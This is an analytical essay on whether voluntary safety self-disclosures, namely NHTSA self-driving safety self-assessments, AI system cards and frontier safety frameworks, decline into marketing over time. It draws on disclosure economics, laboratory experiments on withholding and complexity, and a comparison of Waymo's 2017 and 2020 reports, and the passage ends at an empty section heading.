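# Do voluntary safety self-disclosures drift into marketing documents over time?

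## Three kinds of safety self-disclosure and what drift would look like

A safety self-disclosure is a company's own public account of how safe its product is and how the company knows. Developers of self-driving vehicles publish such accounts, and so do developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. Much of the underlying evidence (simulations, test logs, internal risk reviews) stays with the developer, which decides what to release and also sells rides or subscriptions. It is therefore natural to suspect that documents that began as sober technical reports gradually turn into marketing. This is harder to test than it looks, because several different things can make a set of disclosures look worse from one year to the next, and some of the documents were never technical reports.

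### The documents

The voluntary safety self-assessment (VSSA) began in September 2017, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, issued guidance on vehicles that can drive themselves under at least some conditions. The guidance, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, lists twelve safety topics, including crashworthiness, cybersecurity and the conditions in which the system can operate, and invites companies that test or deploy such vehicles to publish how they address each one. NHTSA intended these documents for the public, "particularly States and consumers". According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, a 2025 paperwork filing, states that require a testing permit review a company's VSSA before issuing the permit. No federal rule requires a VSSA, and NHTSA cannot compel one. It also does not approve VSSAs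 or set a format for them. Its sample, the *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment Template*, covers only one of the twelve topics and calls only for summaries.

System cards grew out of model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 as short forms for recording a machine-learning model's purpose, performance and caveats. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Meta, proposed the system card to cover all the models and data flows that make up a working product. Frontier developers now use the name for the report they publish with a new model, on its capabilities, safety tests, limits and safeguards. The intended audience remains unsettled. In comments gathered for *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Association for Computing Machinery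 had experts and trained readers in mind, while the US Chamber of Commerce wanted cards that an average person could follow. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), now requires the developer of any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to publish a short transparency report at release. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. A system card can serve as that report, and the company chooses what else to include.

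A frontier safety framework covers a company's future conduct more than any one product. The company names the AI capabilities it treats as dangerous, such as help with building a biological weapon, and commits to tighter security, added safeguards or a halt to release when a model reaches them. METR, an AI evaluation group, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its policy that September. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published by December 2025. The main readers are regulators, outside researchers and the company's own staff, who have to apply the policy. The Seoul promise had no legal force, but SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, review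 it yearly and justify any material change within 30 days. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 (DLA Piper, 2026), and the equivalent duty in Illinois starts a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In Europe, companies may sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI). Signatories give the EU's AI Office the full framework and must publish a summary only if one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

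The VSSA is therefore still fully voluntary, while the AI documents become less so each year. But SB 53 mostly lists topics on which developers must describe their approach, and developers largely decide how precise or frank to be.

### What makes a disclosure informative

Suppose that a robotaxi company, an invented one, wants to tell the public how its cars behave around pedestrians at night. It could publish any of these:

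1. "We take pedestrian safety seriously."
2. "Our vehicles undergo rigorous testing to make sure that they stop for pedestrians, day and night."
3. "In closed-course tests at night, our vehicles stopped for pedestrians more than 99 percent of the time."
4. "In March we ran 4,000 night-time tests on a closed course. A dummy in dark clothing stepped out 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 40 km/h. The car failed to stop in 32 runs (0.8 percent). Our previous software, on the same course with the same dummy, failed in 14 of 4,000 (0.35 percent)."

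*Specificity* is how far a statement gives numbers, methods, thresholds or dates that could turn out to be wrong. "We take pedestrian safety seriously" is not specific, because nothing that happens on the road could refute it. "Rigorous testing" is barely better, since the company decides what counts as rigorous. The 99 percent figure is more specific because it could be false, but a reader cannot tell how many runs it rests on or how fast the cars were going. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve real frameworks and found commitments so vague that an outsider could not determine whether the company had kept them.

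*Candor* is the extent to which a document prominently reports facts that count against its publisher. The definition includes prominence because few people will find a failure rate in the last appendix. A document can be specific without being candid. The new software stopped in 99.2 percent of the runs, so "more than 99 percent" is true, but a company hoping to hide that failures had more than doubled would write the same thing. This is selective disclosure, which means publishing favorable facts and omitting unfavorable ones without saying anything false.

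The sample size in the long version also matters. If the two software releases were equally good, a gap as wide as 32 against 14 would occur by chance only about one time in a hundred. With 200 runs each, the company would expect a failure or two from either release and could conclude nothing. The European code lists large enough samples and statistical significance among the signs that a developer's test result is sound.

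*Comparability* is whether a reader can compare a company's disclosure like for like with another company's, or with its own from the year before. The robotaxi company kept the course and the dummy the same, so its two releases are comparable. A rival's release based on a test at 30 km/h is not comparable with either. NTIA concluded that the differences among AI developers' cards "frustrate meaningful comparison". It also found that when a card lacks a piece of information, readers cannot tell whether the developer is hiding it or does not have it. The VSSA's design made comparison difficult from the start. In an earlier paperwork filing, NHTSA expected consumer groups to use the documents for "comparison of systems" but stipulated no format.

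*Verification* means that someone other than the publisher checks a disclosure, with access to the underlying evidence. Unlike the other measures, it depends on what happened around the document, not on the wording. None of the four invented claims has been verified. The company could have made up all 4,000 runs, and the detail would only make the claim more persuasive. The checker's independence also matters. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* counts an evaluator as independent only if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. Illinois has gone furthest among US states. Its law is the first to require a yearly independent audit of a developer's compliance, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues reported in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). For VSSAs, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, objected that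 NHTSA does not ask companies how they will share data that could "validate or contradict safety claims". NHTSA answered that any change would require revising the 2017 guidance, and that no revision was under way.

### Drift and its look-alikes

Drift is a fall in specificity or candor, or a rise in promotional content, across successive disclosures by the same company. A strong sign of drift is that a company answers a question with an adjective where it once gave a number, and the number appears nowhere else. NTIA recorded a small example in Meta's documentation of its Llama language models. In the model card for the first LLaMA, Meta broke down the training data by source: 67 percent from CCNet, a filtered collection of web text, 4.5 percent from the code-sharing site GitHub, and so on. For Llama 2, a few months later, it disclosed a "new mix of data from publicly available sources".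 That is one item in one pair of documents, and a claim of drift needs a longer series. Some disclosures have one. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework between September 2023 and mid-2026. VSSAs have almost no successive versions in which to look for drift. In 2025 NHTSA knew of no company that had ever updated its full VSSA, though two had added an appendix.

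A disclosure can, however, have been promotional from the start, in which case even its first version is thin. This might be true of a VSSA full of assurances, and NHTSA would be partly responsible, since its 2017 guidance describes the document as a chance for companies to "showcase their approach to safety". For each topic, the guidance suggests that the company acknowledge either that it considered the topic during development or that the topic does not apply. A company that wrote little more than that did roughly what the regulator had suggested. Anyone who read its VSSA years later, found it glossy and inferred that it had declined would be wrong.

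When a company publishes nothing, there is no text to judge, so the omission is visible only when someone compares the company's product releases or promises with the documents it has published and their dates. At the end of 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a framework. Late publication also shows up only when someone checks the dates, and even a thorough system card could not inform the model's early users if it came out two months after the model. A study that grades only published documents misses both problems, and may even show an improvement if the companies with the weakest disclosures stop publishing.

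An average can also shift because different companies publish, even if no company changes its behavior. If two companies score 3 on a scale from 0 to 3 in both years, and two newcomers score 1 in the second year, the average falls from 3 to 2 though no company has drifted. Averaging only the companies that published in both years fixes this. The problem matters a good deal for vehicles, where NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* index lists 26 companies and has nine dead links, including Uber's and Lyft's.

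Sometimes a company has moved candid material rather than dropped it. It may shorten its system card and put the test results in a technical report, or leave its VSSA unchanged and update a safety web page instead. To rule this out, a reader has to search everything the company published at about the same time. Even that search will miss some material that is now confidential. Under SB 53, large developers regularly send California's emergency services office summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and the law exempts those summaries from public-records requests. A company may therefore tell the public less without telling the state less. Readers can still detect some omissions, because SB 53 requires a developer that redacts a document it must publish to describe what kind of material it cut and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow.

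The documents may also have improved in ways that are easy to mistake for decline. A company that starts to report its failures will look worse than it did when it kept quiet about them. Dropping a test that every recent model passes removes almost no information, provided the company replaces it with a harder one. To tell improvement from drift, one can check whether the later document includes results that could have embarrassed the company, on tests its product could still fail.

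A company can weaken a commitment in its framework, for instance by raising the level of danger at which it would halt a release, and explain the change in full. Its policy is then laxer, but its disclosure is as candid as before. Critics of a revision often object to the laxer policy, and they may well be right, but that is a different complaint from saying that the disclosure has drifted.

### Why length and tone are poor measures

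The length of a system card is easy to measure but reveals little by itself, because a page of repeated assurances counts the same as a page of failure rates. Extra length can also make results harder to find. If a company adds 100 pages and leaves an awkward result where it was, the card may become more specific but less candid. Some researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, told NTIA that long cards were important but were not serving users or the people whom AI systems affect. A short card doesn't necessarily mean that less is disclosed. According to NTIA, the open research project BigScience published a concise card for its language model BLOOMZ and put the details of the training data in a separate one.

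Tone can be similarly misleading. Adding "we are proud to report" before the 4,000 night-time tests removes no information. Changing "we take pedestrian safety seriously" to "the Company maintains processes designed to address pedestrian safety" makes it sound like a regulatory filing but adds no content. A shift in tone may reflect drift, or it may just mean that lawyers have taken over the drafting from the communications staff.

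A promotional purpose doesn't settle the matter either, because a document can both promote and inform. NHTSA wanted VSSAs to build public "trust, acceptance, and confidence", and states also read them when deciding on permits. A company with a low failure rate has a strong commercial reason to publish it, and the figure is useful to a regulator whatever the motive. Readers need to know whether the company would have published the figure if it had been bad. They can sometimes tell from a long enough series of disclosures, when a company that had reported a test every year omits it in the year its product did worse.

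## What disclosure theory and laboratory experiments predict

Since the late 1970s, economists have studied when a seller that knows the quality of its product will reveal it. They first concluded that the seller almost always will, even if the quality is poor and no law requires disclosure. That conclusion depends on strict assumptions, and most theoretical predictions about safety disclosures come from working out what happens when one of those assumptions fails.

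### Why silence should unravel

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed a sales encounter in which a salesman knows several facts about his product and can report or conceal each one but cannot misstate it. The buyer knows what the salesman wants. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its strategy, the salesman conceals nothing that matters to the purchase. Sanford Grossman (1981) reached the same conclusion by essentially the same argument.

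Suppose that many firms sell a product whose safety runs from 0 to 100, with every score equally common. Each firm knows its own score, and buyers pay one dollar for each point they expect. If no firm published its score, buyers would pay $50 for every product. A firm with a score of 90 would then gain $40 by publishing, and every other firm above 50 would gain something. Once those firms publish, buyers know that the silent firms score below 50, and pay them $25. Now the firms between 25 and 50 do better by publishing. This process, which economists call unraveling, lowers the price paid to silent firms to $12.50, then to $6.25, and so on until only a firm with a score of zero has nothing to gain by publishing.

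Milgrom's proof doesn't need the successive rounds. A firm never accepts less than its product is worth, because it could publish its score and get the full price. Buyers who understand the market pay the right price on average, so if no firm gets less than its product is worth, none can get more by staying silent.

The argument needs all of these premises:

- Every firm has the evidence, and buyers know that it does.
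- Firms cannot lie. Milgrom suggests that a product demonstration or a truth-in-advertising law might ensure this.
- Publishing costs nothing.
- Buyers notice when a firm withholds something. Milgrom admitted that this is extreme, since it amounts to verifying the statement "I have reported everything I know".
- Buyers can absorb everything that a firm publishes.
- Every firm wants buyers to think as well of its product as possible, and everyone agrees which results are good.
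- Buyers think about the firm's motives and draw the unflattering conclusion when something is missing. Firms expect them to do so.

### Reasons to stay silent

Publishing a safety result does cost something. Staff have to write up the test, lawyers have to check the wording, and rivals learn about the product. Call the cost *c*, in dollars. If every firm below some threshold *t* stays silent, buyers pay silent firms *t*/2, the average score in that group. A firm exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

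*t* − *c* = *t*/2, so *t* = 2*c*.

If publishing costs $10, firms scoring below 20 stay silent, and at $30 the cutoff rises to 60. At that higher cost, a firm scoring 55 stays silent even though its product is better than most, because publishing would leave it with $25 and silence brings in $30. Buyers pay the right price on average, since the silent firms' products are worth an average of $30. But they cannot tell a firm scoring 55 from one scoring 5, the difference that matters to someone choosing which car to ride in. If publishing costs $50 or more, no firm publishes.

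Silence can also survive when publishing is free, if some firms have nothing to publish. Milgrom mentioned this possibility and left it unexplored; Ronald Dye worked it out in 1985. Take 200 firms, of which 100 have run the safety test and 100 have not. A firm without a result cannot prove that it has none. The untested products are worth 50 on average. Among the tested ones, the *t* firms that score below *t* stay silent, and their scores average *t*/2. Buyers see one silent group and pay all of it the average. The firm at the threshold is again indifferent, so this average must equal *t*:

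(100 × 50 + *t* × *t*/2) / (100 + *t*) = *t*, which gives *t*² + 200*t* = 10,000, or *t* ≈ 41.4.

About 41 of the 141 silent firms are therefore withholding a poor result, and outsiders can't tell them from the firms that have no result to report. NTIA found the same difficulty with gaps in AI developers' cards. If only a tenth of firms lacked the evidence, the threshold would fall to about 24, and more than two thirds of the silent firms would be withholding a poor result. So as a test becomes routine, fewer firms should stay silent about it, and those that do should be more likely to have a poor result.

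Firms can also choose not to test their products. In the example with 200 firms, a firm that tests and can withhold a bad result expects about $58.60 on average, against $41.40 without the test, so a cheap test is well worth running. If a law instead forces firms to publish every result they hold, and nobody tests, buyers pay $50 for every product. A firm that tests also expects $50 on average, less the cost of the test, so it has no reason to test. A disclosure rule that covers only existing results could therefore reduce testing, unless it also requires the tests.

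Buyers' limited time creates another problem. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only some of the facts, and showed that the salesman will report the most favorable ones. A sensible buyer then assumes that every missing fact is no better than the worst one reported. But to make this correction, the buyer has to know how many facts there are. Suppose that each test of a middling product yields a score that is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and that the firm publishes its best three. The published scores will average about 67 with five tests and about 90 with 20, though the product is the same. A developer that runs more tests each year but publishes only one page of its best results will seem to be making progress without saying anything false.

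### Claims that nobody can check

So far firms could stay silent but not lie. Now suppose they can make false claims without penalty, and buyers have no way to check them. Economists call such claims cheap talk. For example, suppose firms can describe their safety culture only in words. If "safety is our highest priority" brought a better price than "safety is one of several priorities", every firm would use the first phrase, including those for which it was false. Buyers would learn nothing from it and go on paying $50.

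Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can carry some information when the two sides' interests partly coincide. Suppose a developer wants readers to believe its product is 10 points safer than it is on a scale of 0 to 100, but no more, perhaps because careless customers would have accidents and sue. The developer can then credibly convey, at most, whether its score is below or above 30. Readers who get the low message guess 15, and those who get the high one guess 65. A developer with a score of exactly 30 wants them to guess 40, and since both guesses miss that by 25, it has no reason to prefer either message. Readers couldn't trust a more precise report, because developers would exaggerate it. If the developer wants to exaggerate by 25 points or more, its messages convey no information.

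People are somewhat more honest than this. In a cheap-talk game that Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang ran in 2006, senders revealed more than the theory predicted. Still, the theory implies that safety documents will fail in two ways. Companies with poor results will say nothing about matters that outsiders can check, and good and bad companies alike will praise themselves in much the same terms on matters that outsiders can't check.

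Companies also have some choice about which kind of claim to make. A robotaxi company with a bad pedestrian test can leave the topic out, which a careful reader may notice, or promise rigorous testing instead. That promise is cheap talk, and so is a precise failure rate if no outsider can see the test logs and no one would punish the company for making it up.

### What could make the failures grow

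These models describe a single decision, so none of them predicts drift by itself. Drift requires a change in the cost of publishing, the results, or the readers. The example with costs gives an idea of how much each change could matter.

| Situation | Firms that stay silent | Share of firms that publish |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing costs $10 | Scores below 20 | 80 percent |
| The cost rises to $30 | Scores below 60 | 40 percent |
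| Results worsen, so that scores run only from 0 to 50 (cost $10) | Scores below 20 | 60 percent |
| Half of the buyers stop reading the documents (cost $10) | Scores below 40 | 60 percent |

When results worsen, the threshold for publishing stays the same, but more firms fall below it. A reader who follows the same companies for several years would see figures disappear just as they became most useful. When half of the buyers stop reading, publishing earns a firm half as much as before but costs the same, so only firms with better results still publish.

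Readers may have good reasons not to study a whole disclosure. Qu, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Inattention and Disclosure Complexity*, studied a game in which players gain by matching each other's choices, as investors often do. In their laboratory, people who could understand an extra disclosure were less likely to analyse it when they had to coordinate with others, especially if they thought the others would not understand it. Something similar might happen with a long system card. If customers and journalists react only to the headline results, an analyst who wants to predict their reaction gains little from reading the appendices.

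Competition could lead firms to disclose more or less. A firm loses more by staying silent when its rivals publish good results, provided that its customers are skeptical. But rivals also read the documents, which gives the firm a reason not to describe its methods in detail. In theory, competition could also make disclosures less clear. *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) cites a model by Ran Spiegler in which consumers can evaluate only one of a product's many features. Firms respond by making some features attractive and others poor, and more competition can make this worse.

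The effect of liability depends on what the law punishes. Penalties for false statements make a company's claims more credible. But if the law punishes false figures while tolerating omissions and vague praise, publishing figures becomes the riskier choice, and a cautious lawyer will delete them. Stricter liability could then make disclosures less informative even as it reduces false statements.

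Companies may also write disclosures with regulators and auditors in mind. Jin and colleagues describe a model by Eduardo Perez-Richet and Delphine Prady in which a certifier has to understand a report before approving it. Complexity makes the report harder to understand, which can lead the certifier to lower its standard, so even firms with good products may make their reports more complex.

As more developers run the same tests, fewer can plausibly claim to have no result, so silence becomes harder to excuse. This should work against drift. But new tests keep appearing, and there will usually be some for which a developer can still plausibly claim to have no result.

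### Experiments on silence

Whether unraveling happens in practice depends heavily on how readers interpret silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory. One participant, the sender, learned a secret number and could only report it truthfully or stay silent. Another participant, the receiver, then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. In theory, receivers should take silence to mean the lowest number, so senders should report every higher number.

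Senders reported favorable numbers and withheld unfavorable ones. Unless they got repeated feedback, many receivers were not skeptical enough of silence, judging by both their guesses and their stated beliefs. Senders withheld more when they expected receivers to guess generously, and their expectations were accurate on average, so withholding was a sensible response.

Such readers change the result of the free-disclosure example. If half of the buyers take silence to mean an average product, worth $50, and the other half correctly infer a value of *t*/2, a silent firm gets the average of the two. The threshold rises from zero to about 33, so a third of firms stay silent even though publishing is free and every firm has the evidence.

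When participants in this game learned the true number after every round, disclosure moved much closer to the full disclosure that theory predicts. Receivers who have guessed 3 a few times when the sender stayed silent, and then learned that the number was 1, start to guess lower. Senders with middling numbers then have a reason to report them.

Real safety reports cover many topics, which may make readers more suspicious of gaps. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* argues that when a sender discloses some attributes and hides others, the receiver may find it easier to work out why the others are hidden, and that a sender who anticipates this might disclose more. The idea draws on earlier experiments in which people handled problems with several contingencies better when the presentation helped them focus on each one.

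### Experiments on complexity

Many disclosure laws require companies to disclose information but let them choose the format. In *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2022) ran an experiment in which senders had to report the truth but could choose how hard the report was to read. Senders chose complex reports more than half of the time and profited from doing so.

In the 2018 version of the study, a computer drew a secret number from 1 to 10 each round, and the sender chose how many numbers the report would contain, from one to 20. A report of length one showed the receiver the secret number itself, while in longer reports the receiver had to add up the numbers to find it. A 3, for example, might be reported as 7, −4, 9, −10 and 1. Receivers had 60 seconds to guess. A correct guess earned the receiver about 73 cents, and a guess of 10 earned the sender the same amount, whatever the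 secret number was. The main sessions, at a Harvard Business School laboratory, had 294 participants, all aged 25 or younger and 72 percent of them undergraduates. Each session lasted 30 rounds, and after every round both players learned the secret number, the length of the report and the guess.

The unraveling argument also applies here. If receivers assume that a long report means the secret number is 1, every sender with a higher number should keep the report short. Yet senders used five numbers or fewer in under half of their reports, even in the second half of the session. With practice, they increasingly sent short reports when the secret number was 8 or more and reports of at least 15 numbers when it was 3 or less. For secret numbers in between, they used the long form about a third of the time. This strategy worked, as receivers guessed too high when the secret number was low or middling,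 even in the later rounds.

Jin and colleagues then tried to find out why receivers failed to learn. Mistakes in addition alone could not explain the high guesses, because a model of receivers who made such mistakes but otherwise reasoned correctly did not predict them. Two other explanations fitted the data: receivers might not have realised that senders used complexity to hide low numbers, or they might have trusted their own arithmetic too much. When the economists asked participants about both, they found that receivers understood the senders' strategy but overestimated how many sums they had got right. A receiver who adds 20 numbers, gets 6 and feels sure of the answer sees no reason to guess lower because of the sender's motives.

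This laboratory result comes closest to drift. The rules and payments stayed the same for 30 rounds, yet senders got better at obscuring bad numbers while receivers kept overrating them. In the silence game, feedback moved behavior in the opposite direction. If companies and their readers learn in the same way, a developer whose readers have started to ask about missing results would do better to hide them in a hard-to-read document than to omit them. A study that counts only which topics a document covers would record that change as an improvement.

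However, a document that is hard to read is weak evidence of bad news. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* found that companies' filings are harder to read when the news is either very good or very bad. Vague wording can also obscure a result without lying, but it seems simpler to remedy. In a model and an experiment, Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann found that rules requiring precision help naive readers.

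### From secret numbers to safety reports

Students playing for cents are poor stand-ins for the people who read safety reports. A permit official or a specialist journalist has more experience and more at stake, and may be more suspicious of gaps. But experts may be just as overconfident as students about their ability to digest a 200-page document. These experiments can't settle either question, because they didn't test experts or ask participants to read documents.

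The laboratory setup also deliberately kept players from building reputations. Players were anonymous and changed partners, so a sender who hid a low number rarely met the same receiver in the next round. A developer publishes under its own name for years, and people who catch it hiding a result can trust its next report less. This should make companies more forthcoming than the students were, at least about facts that are likely to come out.

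Many of the facts that safety reports cover may not come out for a long time. Receivers in the feedback sessions became skeptical of silence because they learned the truth within moments. Customers get this kind of feedback on everyday faults, such as a chatbot that invents facts or a robotaxi that blocks traffic, but almost none on rare disasters. If a developer underestimates the chance that its model could help someone build a weapon, readers will learn very little about the mistake from several years without an incident. For such risks, the sessions without feedback are probably the better guide, and receivers in those sessions were not skeptical enough of silence.

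The messages in the games were also much simpler than a safety report. The software guaranteed that every report was true, whereas readers of a system card often have to trust the developer's account of its own tests. Everyone in the laboratory agreed that 10 was better than 1, but a high score on a test of hacking ability may impress a customer who wants a capable model and alarm a regulator. A developer that writes for both has reasons to exaggerate the result and to play it down, and its choice cannot be predicted from a game with a single receiver.

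## Automated-vehicle safety self-assessments since 2016

VSSAs are older than system cards and frontier safety frameworks, so they have had the most time to drift. But they are an awkward test case because the government asked for little from the start, and a critic called the first one marketing within months of its release.

### From a letter to a public summary

The federal government first asked for safety assessments in September 2016, in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy. NHTSA invited each company to send it a letter about fifteen safety topics. The letter was voluntary, although the transportation department had considered making it mandatory, as Laing reported in the Detroit News article *Few Carmakers Submit Self-Driving Car Safety Reports* (2018).

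A year later the Trump administration replaced the policy with the guidance that created the VSSA. NHTSA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2018 paperwork filing, lists the changes. NHTSA cut three topics: privacy, ethical considerations, and registration and certification. It also dropped a request for data sharing and excluded Level 2 systems, which steer and brake but need a driver's constant supervision. Companies would now address the public instead of NHTSA, and the agency's estimate of the work involved fell from 1,380 hours to 600. One of the four public comments on the change objected that NHTSA was asking for less information. Because NHTSA reduced its requests before any company published a VSSA, a study that begins with the first published VSSA will miss the reduction.

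The one-page template that NHTSA issued with the guidance uses an imaginary four-seat vehicle with two large doors to show what a manufacturer might publish about crashworthiness. Its suggestions include summarizing crash simulations and physical tests, the benchmarks for those tests, and how the design would reduce injuries to pedestrians. A company could follow every suggestion without disclosing how its vehicle had performed.

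This was hard to reconcile with NHTSA's hope, stated in the 2018 filing, that consumer groups would use VSSAs to compare systems and identify risks. The agency planned no review and allowed one hour of staff time to read each document, which would have taken a company 600 hours to write. By 2025 NHTSA had removed comparison from its list of expected uses, but it still expected readers to identify risks.

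NHTSA's *Paperwork Reduction Act Statement for the Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* lists four purposes for the documents: to show that companies are considering safety, to show that they are talking to the Department of Transportation, to encourage industry norms and to build public trust. None of them is to tell readers how safe the vehicles are. A company could meet all four without publishing a failure rate, and one with a high failure rate would probably build more trust by leaving it out.

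### The first reports

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, published the first voluntary safety self-assessment, the 43-page *On the Road to Fully Self-Driving*, in October 2017. It explains how the sensors and software work, lists 47 driving skills that Waymo tests, and describes a mock city where people jump out of canvas bags in front of the cars. It also opens with a mission statement and promotes a public education campaign that Waymo had helped launch that month.

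Consumer Watchdog (2017), a California advocacy group, asked in November 2017 how often the technology failed. A few months later, its project director, John Simpson, complained in the group's *Companies' Failure to Publish Robot Car Safety Self-Assessments* that Waymo's report "reads more like a marketing brochure than a detailed safety assessment". He gave Waymo some credit for publishing a report, since no other developer had. By September 2018 GM and Ford had also published reports, and Simpson told Laing that all three resembled slick brochures and did not show which tests the cars had passed.

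Simpson was not a neutral reader, since he also led the group's campaign against Google's dominance of the internet. Laing attributed the brochure criticism to "safety advocates" in general but quoted only him. Still, the text of Waymo's report largely supports him. Waymo gave many numbers, but most describe effort: 3.5 million miles on public roads, up to 8 million simulated miles a day, and more than 20,000 scenarios staged at a 91-acre test site. It gave no crash count, and no pass rate for any of the 47 skills. In the longest worked example, a left turn at a flashing yellow arrow in Mesa, Arizona, Waymo explained how it copied the intersection into its simulator, varied the traffic thousands of times and taught the car to inch forward. It reported success but did not say how often the car completed the turn correctly.

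The most candid passage is about a system that Waymo had abandoned. In 2012 the company tested a car that drove itself on the freeway but needed its driver to take over at a moment's notice, and found that drivers trusted it too much and stopped watching the road properly. The admission is useful to readers, but it did Waymo little harm because the company presented it under the heading "The Case for Full Autonomy", as a reason to favor the product it was then developing.

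GM's report had 33 pages and Ford's had 44. Laing quoted GM's promise to keep human testers in its vehicles "until they are capable of safe, fully driverless operation", which is hard to check without a definition of "capable". The reports also contained some checkable claims, such as Ford's statement that two people rode in every test vehicle.

Most of the industry published nothing, although 55 companies had permission to test in California. Honda told the newspaper it had no plan to publish a VSSA in the near future, Volkswagen said it would publish one when the time was appropriate, and Toyota said it would continue to explore the idea. According to the theory of unraveling, customers assume the worst about companies that don't disclose. These companies evidently didn't expect that reaction, and in 2018 few of them had any customers for self-driving vehicles.

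NHTSA had counted 16 disclosures by June 2019, according to *Perspective on Voluntary Safety Self-Assessments* (Williams, 2019), a set of slides from an NHTSA official. Williams called the template "flexible – not prescriptive" and noted that some companies discussed each topic at length while others took a more basic approach. The slides include four passages, without company names, on what a vehicle does when something breaks. In one, the company wrote that its vehicle would turn on the hazard lights, sound the horn, hold the steering in its last position and slow down at a constant rate. A video of a breakdown could disprove this. Another company wrote that its vehicle would slow down or pull over "as appropriate", which is much harder to disprove. None of the four passages gives a stopping distance or how many times a vehicle had needed to stop this way.

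These early documents contain few results that later reports could drop. If a company's first report has no crash counts or test failures, a study that checks only for lost results will find no decline, however promotional the company's later reports become. Drift could still occur through the loss of technical detail, which Waymo's first report contained more of.

### Waymo's 2017 and 2020 editions

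Waymo published a new edition of its voluntary safety self-assessment (VSSA) in September 2020 (Waymo, 2020). NHTSA evidently missed it, since the agency wrote in 2025 that it knew of no company that had updated its VSSA. There were probably other editions. VentureBeat's *Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 18 accidents over 20 months*, from late 2020, refers to a report every year since 2017. *Waymo Safety Methodology* (2026), an online overview that gets some details wrong, lists editions from 2018 and February 2021.

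The 2020 edition has the same outline as the first and much of the same wording, which makes the changes easy to find.

| Topic | October 2017 | September 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Miles on public roads | 3.5 million | More than 20 million |
| Crashes | No count | No count |
| Driving skills tested | 47 listed, no pass rates | The same 47, no pass rates |
| Basis of the safety program | Names two standards, MIL-STD-882E and ISO 26262 | Names only the industries: aerospace, automotive and defense |
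| Monitoring during heat tests | More than 200 measurements per second | Monitoring "built into" the sensors and computers |
| Protection from hacking | Driving computers and maps inaccessible from wireless connections | "Layers of security" |
| Weather | Can drive in light to moderate rain | Developing technology for "a variety of weather conditions" |
| Driverless rides | No figures | 5–10 percent of 1,000–2,000 weekly rides |
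| Keeping test drivers alert | Training | Training, reaction tests, fatigue detection and in-car tasks |

The hacking row shows the most serious loss. A security researcher could have disproved Waymo's 2017 claim by reaching the driving computers over a wireless connection, but almost no break-in would disprove the 2020 wording. Waymo may have had good reasons for the change, perhaps because the design was different by then or a lawyer found the old sentence too absolute. A vague statement is better than a false one, but Waymo didn't tell its readers that anything had changed, so they can't know whether the cars had become easier to attack.

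Waymo's description of how it released new software also became less specific. The 2017 version included a test, though with no numerical threshold. Cars had to show that they could "safely and consistently travel a predetermined route" before the whole fleet received an update. According to the 2020 version, Waymo sent updates to the fleet gradually, once it had gained "greater confidence" in them, without naming a test.

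Other edits look like the work of lawyers. In 2017 Waymo wrote that its cars could "see" up to 300 meters, but in 2020 it wrote that it had designed them to respond to objects at that distance. It also stopped saying that its software could predict what other road users intended, and said instead that the software was designed to do so. The new phrases are a little harder to refute, but they don't make the document more promotional.

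Some of the new material is more informative than anything in the first edition. The ride figures imply that Waymo was providing only about 50 to 200 fully driverless rides a week in early 2020, a modest number for a company that advertised the world's first public self-driving ride service. Waymo also reported that the driverless area covered about 50 square miles. It acknowledged that test drivers get tired or bored as the cars improve. To address this, it said, drivers took a reaction test when they arrived at work, and an alert went off in the car if they closed their eyes or looked away from the road. Waymo didn't report how often the alert went off.

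The promotional content changed too. A new passage headed "Why They Love Using It" describes the dark mode on the passenger screen and a zoomable view of what the car detects. The phrase "World's Most Experienced Driver" was already in the 2017 report, but by 2020 it had a trademark symbol and appeared in the mission statement. However, Waymo also removed a comparison between its engineering and NASA's Mars rover. It cut the introduction's claim that 94 percent of crashes involve human error, a figure that helps companies sell a replacement for human drivers. The only shortcoming of its ride service that Waymo discussed was imprecise pickup and drop-off spots.

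The 2020 edition also contains mistakes. Waymo described its test site once as 91 acres with more than 20,000 scenarios and once as 113 acres with more than 40,000. A caption gives 8 million simulated miles a day, while the text on the same page gives about 20 million. An infographic puts the number of people over 40 in the United States with impaired vision at 12 billion. The errors don't suggest deceit, since they don't make the cars look safer, but they do suggest that nobody inside or outside the company had checked the document closely.

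The technical description drifted only mildly toward marketing, and the new facts about rides and fatigue make up for some of the loss. Waymo said as little about crashes in 2020 as it had in 2017.

### Where the detail went

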